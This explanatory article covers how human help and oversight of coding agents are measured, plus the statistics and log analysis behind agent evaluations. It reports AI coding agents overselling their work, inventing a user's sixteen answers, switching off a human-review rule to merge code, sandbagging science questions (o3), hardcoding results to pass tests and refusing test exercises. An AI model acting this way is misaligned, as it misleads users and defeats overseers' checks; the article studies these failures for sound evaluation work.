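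Clearing the few remaining obstacles can still be essential. The OpenClaw bug crashed the session each time it occurred, and the team's patch had to reset the agents 19 times across the two runs.

Judgement was a much bigger weakness, but it's less clear what kind of help would fix it. The AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the faults that the experts later found, including the hand-picked data, but the agents gave these criticisms about the same weight as minor complaints. An experienced researcher might have helped by saying which fault mattered most and what to try instead, much as Papailiopoulos did with his suggestion about bytes. No agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received such advice.

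Catching a false success requires less expertise than finding a solution, since the person only has to know the rules and check whether the agent followed them. Papailiopoulos's question about the transformer was enough to get Claude Code to replace an invalid design. Codex listed its shortcuts when he asked but kept using them. Catching the problem kept him from reporting a failure as a success, though it didn't make Codex succeed.

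Other agents can do some of this checking. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but found five cases where a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to check the subagents' work, and it caught all five. An agent may be less reliable at checking its own work, because the shortcut that misled it the first time could seem reasonable again.

### Will agents always need people?

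Wang and colleagues, who doubt that less human help is the right goal, name four abilities for researchers to develop instead:

- *Task alignment:* the agent understands what the user wants.
- *Steerability:* the agent changes course as the user intends when the user steps in.
- *Verification:* the user can tell whether the agent's work is right.
- *Adaptability:* the agent improves as it gains experience with the user and the project.

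They also propose ways to measure each one. For verification, they use how often a user's verdict is correct. If a user judges 100 pieces of code and is right about 70, the score is 0.7. An agent could pass every automated test and still score badly if its code is too long or confusing for the user to judge.

The most serious objection to research on how people can help agents is that it could be out of date by the time anyone uses it. If agents keep improving, people may soon have little to add. Nadgir and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because the agent usually needed no help on well-defined tasks.

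Wang and colleagues reply that people will still have to decide what they want, because many choices are personal or depend on information that only one person has. An agent that becomes better at programming still won't know, for example, whether a customer prefers a red button or a blue one.

This answer works well for help that conveys preferences, but less well for help that conveys expertise. The suggestion to use bytes and the criticism of hand-picked data didn't depend on anyone's private preferences. A better model might propose using bytes unprompted and give proper weight to the criticism of the data.

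Wang and colleagues also argue that training agents only to work alone won't make them good collaborators. They point out that GPT-3 became the much more useful ChatGPT after OpenAI trained it on people's preferences. The example shows that training for human use can help, but it doesn't show that coding agents will always need the same help.

Researchers could test the objection by giving successive models the same tasks with no help, with expert advice, and with answers to questions about the user's preferences. If the objection is right about expertise, expert advice should help less as models improve, but agents should still need to ask what the user wants.

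## Records of human intervention in everyday use

The experiments on human help covered a few dozen sessions in total. The companies that make coding agents have records of millions of sessions, in which users intervened whenever they liked. These records show how much help agents get in ordinary work, but they are harder to interpret than an experiment because users choose their own tasks and decide how closely to watch the agent.

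### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed public figures, covering its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic measures the length of a turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to an influx of new users and a return from hobby projects to office work after the holidays.

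Turn length is a poor measure of ability because it measures elapsed time rather than work done. A model can finish the same job in a shorter turn by running faster or by dividing the job among subagents, while a model that gets stuck and keeps trying has a longer turn.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Another is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans nearly five hours (its 50% time horizon). Anthropic warns that this figure measures human working time, so it isn't directly comparable with turn length. A user who expects the agent to fail half the time on such tasks also has good reason to check on it sooner.

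### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Suppose a new user approves 20 commands one by one, and a year later lets the agent run 20 similar commands without approving each one, but interrupts it once. The number of interventions has fallen from 20 to one if approvals count, but risen from zero to one if only interruptions do. Either way, the agent itself may be no better or worse than before.

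Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That's plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also be setting harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). A user who changes the requirements hasn't found a fault in the agent. The largest group combines mistakes with facts that only the user knew, so nobody can tell from these percentages how many interventions were avoidable.

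Claude stopped itself for different reasons. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled and asked for missing credentials or access in 12%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that guessed instead of asking would have longer turns and appear more autonomous.

### Human input inside Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, using a survey, interviews and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The February 2026 post added figures for the rest of 2025.

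| Measure of internal use | Earlier average | Later average |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 (August 2025) |
| Longest series of tool calls without human input | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 (August 2025) |
| Estimated task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 (February 2025) | 3.8 (August 2025) |
| Human interventions per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

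The August figure is 4.1 in one count and 5.4 in the other, so the two must differ in what they count or which sessions they cover. Joining them into one trend from 6.2 to 3.3 would therefore be wrong.

While each count of interventions fell, tasks became more complex between February and August, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December. Together, these changes are better evidence of growing ability than a fall in interventions alone. But Claude judged both how difficult the later tasks were and whether they had succeeded.

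The survey suggests less autonomy. The 132 engineers and researchers used Claude in 59% of their work on average, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. They may have differed on whether fully delegated work could still need a quick check. Their answers weren't anonymous. The survey also dates from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best models available, so the share may well be higher now.

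### OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, has more recent figures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers set, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

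Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports this as the tasks having "required" an intervention. OpenAI does say that agents need a lot of steering, but the statistic only records that somebody stepped in, whether or not the agent needed it.

The percentage is easy to misread because it covers only successful tasks. Suppose agents complete 30 of 100 tasks alone, complete 40 with help, and fail the other 30. People helped with 57% of the successes, but agents completed 30% of all the tasks alone, not 43%.

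The time estimates are another source of error. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a language model's estimates of task length with people's estimates for 34 samples. The model's estimates were, on average, within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with occasional larger misses. They tracked the human estimates fairly closely across short and long tasks, but an error of two to three times could put a two-hour task in the four-to-eight-hour group.

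In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that even on tasks in OpenAI's chart that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that agents succeed alone 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. On METR's own software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

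Naam's reading is a useful corrective to forecasts based on benchmarks, but 15 minutes isn't a measure of what the agents could do alone. In METR's tests, nobody steps in, so an agent that goes wrong has a chance to recover. If a researcher at OpenAI steps in early, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have recovered. Researchers may also know things about a project that they forgot to include in the instructions. Naam accepts that the tasks aren't the same, and this probably accounts for some of the gap.

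### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index rates how large a part Claude plays in the company's AI research and development. At the upper levels, Claude collaborates with people, leads the work, or completes it autonomously. People still supervise when Claude leads, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

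Naam, citing Anthropic's chart, reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks and completed none autonomously. If his figure also applies to August, Claude collaborated on about two-thirds of the work without leading it.

The index doesn't count interventions, so a task can be classed as led by Claude even if a researcher corrects Claude several times. Because the levels are broad, a modest change in how people work could move many tasks from one level to the next. The rise from under 1% to 26% is a large change in who directs the work, but it doesn't measure how much more capable Claude became.

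Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that rates work from written records can miss a conversation in which a researcher chose the direction, and so overstate Claude's contribution. It can also understate it. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels for its February post, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there had been none. Without an independent check of the index, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which error is more common.

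METR later spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR broadly agrees that the top level of the index is empty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

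### Why fewer interventions need not mean more ability

People are selective about the tasks they hand over. The staff Anthropic interviewed gave Claude work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and usually kept high-level design for themselves. If users get better at choosing suitable tasks, interventions per task fall even if the agent stays the same. For example, suppose easy tasks need two interventions each and hard ones need eight. A team that hands over equal numbers of each will average five interventions per task. If it later chooses easy tasks five-sixths of the time, the average falls to three.

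People's choice of tasks can also hide an improvement, because interventions may stay level or rise if people give a better model harder tasks. Anthropic's estimates suggest that its staff gave Claude harder work during 2025, so the fall in human turns may understate how much the agent improved.

Trust also grows with use. One engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which he used at first only on unfamiliar routes and later on his daily commute. A user who has stopped questioning Claude Code's work will correct it less often, including when it is wrong.

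A log of forty-five minutes without an intervention also looks the same whether the user read every line or was away. On hard tasks, close supervision becomes impractical. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people helped only when agents lacked ability, one would expect more involvement on the complex tasks.

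A user who abandons a session after one bad answer leaves a record with hardly any interventions, even though the agent failed. Counting only successful sessions removes this problem, but the evaluator then has to know which sessions succeeded, and even the user may not know that.

### False reports of success

A user has no reason to step in if the agent reports that everything works. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for false or exaggerated reports in 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and others from the group's own work. It counted a session as overselling if the agent gave the user a materially better picture of the work than the log supported.

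Overselling occurred in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions. Most cases were mild. In one, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page behind the login screen. Transluce classified 1.8% of sessions as severe because the claim was blatantly false or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions but returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented an answer to each question, wrote the answers into a file for other agents to follow and presented them as the user's decisions. The confused user then asked where the answers had come from. A program that counted the user's replies in this log could have recorded sixteen human contributions when there were none.

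Transluce also looked for agents that weakened checks on their work without permission. It found this in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, including 1.9% that were severe. One agent switched off the rule that required a human review, merged its code and switched the rule back on. It had told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging.

The rubric counts a false claim even if the agent or user later corrects it, so these percentages don't measure how often errors went unnoticed. They also aren't a general rate for coding agents. In Transluce's own sessions, overselling occurred in only 5.7% and was severe in 0.1%, and a single SWE-chat user accounted for almost half the severe cases of weakened checks. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to make the judgements, then GPT-5.6 Sol to argue against each severe finding and so reduce false alarms. Transluce found lies by omission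 harder to detect, so it may have missed some.

Even so, severe cases occur in about one session in 50, which is enough to distort intervention counts. An agent that invents an approval can appear to have been supervised when it wasn't, and one that hides a failed test can appear to have needed no help.

### Who wrote the code and who directed the work

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Three months later, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development and, on Naam's reading of the chart, completed none of it autonomously. These figures are compatible because people can direct the work without writing any of the code, as OpenAI showed by building a product with no hand-written code.

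People also have to check what agents write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time, even instant code would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

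Agent running time has a similar limitation. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. When several agents try different solutions to one problem, all their running time counts towards the total, even if the researcher discards most of their work.

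### What outsiders can check

The companies report nearly all these figures about their own products. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to declare that it had met its "automated research intern" goal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published definitions, charts and some of their methods, which allowed Naam to reach a different conclusion from the same data. But outsiders can't read the sessions to judge whether a person intervened. Privacy rules prevented even Anthropic's researchers from manually inspecting the customer data behind their February post.

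METR's access let its review include informal polls in which staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

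Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the details would reveal trade secrets and help other developers speed up. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, objects that this leaves readers with a lot of guesswork.

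Transluce's study is easier to check because SWE-chat is public and Transluce has published its rubrics and raw data. Anyone who thinks the rubric is too strict can change it and judge the sessions again.

Companies that use coding agents could also collect their own figures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turns from Claude Code's activity records and combines them with data from GitHub. Jellyfish sells software analytics and keeps its dataset private, but a customer could apply the same method to its own teams. It could then ask engineers to label a random sample of interventions to find out how many corrected the agent's mistakes and how many were changes of mind.

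## What one or a few runs can establish

AI companies have records of millions of sessions, while an open-world evaluation may consist of a single run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that critics can easily dismiss such evaluations as unscientific, because the sample is often one, every team designs its own task, and nobody can repeat a run exactly. They don't claim that evaluators can fully overcome these limitations. How much the limitations matter depends on what the evaluator claims to have found.

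### What a success proves

One genuine success proves that an agent can do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. One way to quantify this is a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the lowest success rate at which a result this good would still happen 5% of the time. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* has a *p*^*n* chance of succeeding in all of *n* independent attempts. Setting *p*^*n* to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*). The same reasoning gives an upper bound when every attempt fails.

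| Attempts | If all succeed, the true rate is probably at least | If all fail, the true rate is probably at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

An evaluator would need 29 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. At the App Store experiment's price of about $1,000 a run, the runs would cost about $29,000.

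The bounds apply only to the same agent attempting the same task under the same conditions. An agent's success in publishing five breathing apps would reveal little about how it would handle an app that takes payments. The attempts must also be independent. If the evaluators repair the scaffold after each run, the fifth attempt isn't a repeat of the first.

### Attempts that nobody reports

An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (its pass@10). For a set of tasks, evaluators usually report pass@k as the share the agent solved at least once in *k* attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, and the newest models solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

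If a team publishes only its one success, readers may think the agent succeeded on the first try. If the team was willing to try up to ten times and would have published any success, the lower bound on the agent's success rate is about 0.5%, rather than the 5% it would be for a single planned run. The same problem arises if ten teams try once each and only the successful one publishes.

Estimating pass@k from a small sample takes some care. With one success in ten attempts, the obvious way to estimate pass@5 is to treat 10% as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method gives answers that are too low on average. Its alternative is to ask what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains a success. For *c* successes in *n* attempts,

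pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Half of all groups of five contain the one successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. It is still a rough estimate, since it depends on a single success.

### Why a failure proves little

After one failed attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%. Chance is also only one of the possible explanations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases where agents scored badly for reasons other than lack of ability:

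- *Missing tools.* Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked.
- *Small budgets.* In another set of hacking tests, results kept improving as agents used more tokens (the chunks of text that models process), up to 50 million.
- *Faulty scoring.* A bug in scoring the HCAST software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.
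- *Deliberate failure.* In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

Refusals can have the same effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one model didn't engage with the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly repeated that it couldn't comply, often typing this into the tool for submitting answers. The scoring program recorded these attempts as failures, but they were not evidence of whether the model could have solved the exercises.

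Evaluators can learn more from a failure if the log shows that the agent had working tools, enough budget and a clear task. In the second CRUX experiment, for example, the agents did all the engineering and left more than half of their model budgets unspent. A lack of money therefore probably doesn't explain why their papers were rejected, though another attempt might have gone better.

### Benchmarks also need repeat runs

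The objection to a sample of one also applies to benchmark scores based on a single run of each agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes running six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, according to a summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). An improvement of two or three points, which is common in published comparisons, could therefore be luck.

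*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from the same research that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, while detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Many benchmarks use far fewer runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, runs some models three times and others once, and warns that grade differences of about 0.01 don't establish a ranking.

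Benchmarks still have a large advantage here. With 500 tasks, good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out, so even one run can reveal a 15-point difference between two agents. An open-world evaluation with one task has no other tasks to offset the luck.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

The gap between what an agent can do and what it does every time hasn't closed as models have improved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times, and neither benchmark is mainly about coding. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research and file handling. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers, and the comparison uses only the 26 tasks that an earlier review found free of errors.

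The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- *Consistency* is high if repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- *Robustness* is high if the agent copes with failed tools, new data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is high if the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.

Safety has a separate score, because an average could hide rare but disastrous errors.

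Over 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failed tools well, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Their confidence matched their average success rate more closely than before, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong.

Part of the gap may come from how the paper measures outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. No successes also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This keeps consistency separate from ability, but it means that an agent's score falls from 1 to 0.04 when it goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five. Most customers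 would prefer the improved agent. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so other scaffolds might give different results. Its practical point would hold even if the scores changed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds unattended.

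### How log analysis works

Log analysis can't increase the number of runs, but it gets more evidence out of each one. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, illustrate their procedure with agents that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises:

1. *Choose the purpose.* They wanted to know whether a fault in the evaluation had lowered the scores.
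2. *Organise the logs.* They removed incomplete runs and stored details such as the task and score in a standard form.
3. *Read some of them.* In several low-scoring runs, the agent had called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway.
4. *Narrow the question.* They now asked whether refusals had caused the failures, and listed the signs of a refusal to look for.
5. *Build a scanner*, which is an automated search for a pattern in the logs. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed refusals with different wording, so they had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.
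6. *Check the scanner.* People label a sample of logs, and the evaluators compare these labels with the scanner's. The sample must include logs that the scanner didn't flag, or nobody will learn what it missed.
7. *Analyse the results.* The evaluators can then compare how often the behaviour occurs across models, tasks or outcomes.

Scanners that use language models may start solving the exercise in the log instead of grading it, or report something that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, and splitting up long logs because models tend to miss things in the middle.

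An open-world evaluation with one run gives the last step very little to work with. Its evaluators depend much more on careful reading.

### Three inferences that logs can test

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people who use a benchmark score to decide whether to deploy an agent make three inferences. They infer the agent's ability from its score, then infer its usefulness in real work and its safety in use from that ability. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and people can't tell from the score alone.

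Kirgis and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores reflect ability by examining logs from 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some answer keys required actions that the airline's policy forbade, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had database or grading errors. The models' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times in a row, was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which is why removing them nearly doubled the score.

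Thirteen tasks bear on whether an agent's measured ability carries over to real work. In these tasks, a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Real customers may push harder and more often than the simulated ones, so the two models could perform very differently in a call centre.

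Evaluators can't infer an agent's safety from its ability without knowing how it succeeds or fails. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project can both score zero, and evaluators can tell them apart only by reading the log.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where an unexpected shortcut may not be available. This is their reply to people who say that an agent that finds such a shortcut deserves credit for succeeding. The reply is weaker for some open-world evaluations, because a published app or a working compiler has value however the agent produced it. Evaluators would still want to know about the shortcut before predicting that the agent could repeat the result.

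A language model's reading of the logs also needs checking. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 caught 92% of the faulty tasks, but only 66% of the tasks it flagged were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96%, and 73% of its flags were right. Human reviewers disagreed too, as a separate review by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks. A language model is therefore useful for listing suspicious cases, but a person still has to review them.

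### What 21,730 runs revealed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but several findings are about the evaluations themselves.

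In 21 of 36 comparisons, a model's accuracy was the same or lower at a higher reasoning setting. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the extra cost.

The logs showed agents searching the web for a benchmark's answers instead of doing the research, and writing plausible results into their code to pass tests. Some agents took actions that would have caused harm in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, since agents also met obstacles in runs that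 succeeded.

Agents that checked their own work were more likely to succeed, by 13% to 87% depending on the benchmark. Checking may have helped them, but it may also be easier to check work that is going well. Evaluators would have to randomly assign agents to check or not check their work to separate these explanations.

The logs also showed a mistake that could not have been found from the scores. A scaffold from τ-bench's official repository included some of the benchmark's tasks in its worked examples, so agents could see part of the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

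### What log readers miss

According to Kapoor and colleagues, the log of one long project can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a person can read. Reading a sample leaves the same uncertainty as running an agent a few times. An evaluator who reads 30 randomly chosen logs and finds no cheating can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one run in ten involves cheating. An automated scanner can cover every log, but it finds only what someone thought to look for. The UK AI Security Institute ran its language-model scans on only part of its 6,390 logs and accepted the results without validating them.

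Log analysis is still usually cheaper than running the agent again, because the agent's model processes a growing record at every step, while a scanner needs to read the finished log only a few times.

### Cost, changing websites and agents that recognise a test

The cost of one successful run can be much lower than the average cost of getting a success, which includes the failed attempts. If an agent succeeds one time in ten and each attempt costs $1,000, a success costs about $10,000 on average. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget where evaluators can afford to measure it. Evaluators should also record how many tokens the agent used, because prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release.

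Repeating an open-world evaluation a year later may not give a fair comparison, even with identical instructions. Websites change, and so do the rules of services such as the App Store. More than half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, changed within a year. The newer agent may also find a description of the first experiment online. If it succeeds where the older agent failed, evaluators will find it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from changes online. They can avoid this by testing both agents at the same time, if the old one is still available.

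Evaluators can also reveal a test by accident. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a folder called "benchmark". If an agent knows it is being tested, a genuine success still counts, as the App Store team argued, but failures are harder to interpret because the agent might have failed on purpose. Its behavior is also weaker evidence of how it would act when it thinks nobody is watching.

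### Repeating a run and rechecking its logs

As with the large software projects, the only account of an open-world evaluation often comes from the people who ran it. One entry in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, a design tool built with OpenAI's Codex, had no independent evaluation or live demonstration. Even an honest experimenter may overlook a mistake or forget to mention a hint given to the agent.

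Published logs let outsiders check a team's account of its run by looking for unreported help, reclassifying human interventions or searching for invented facts. To learn how often the agent would succeed, someone has to repeat the task, because the logs cover only the original run. A second success would be evidence that the first wasn't a fluke, but it wouldn't show whether the first team had described its run accurately.

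Rechecking can correct a result without new runs. Readers of an early version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found a mistake in how it calculated outcome consistency, and the paper's authors corrected it. But outsiders can examine only the logs they receive, so a team that publishes every log from its successful run and none from nine failures still gives a misleading picture. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing the number of attempts in advance and publishing the logs from every attempt.

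Publishing the logs also carries a risk, since a future agent could find them and copy the solution. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. This would protect the task, but readers would have to trust a small group of evaluators instead of checking the logs themselves.
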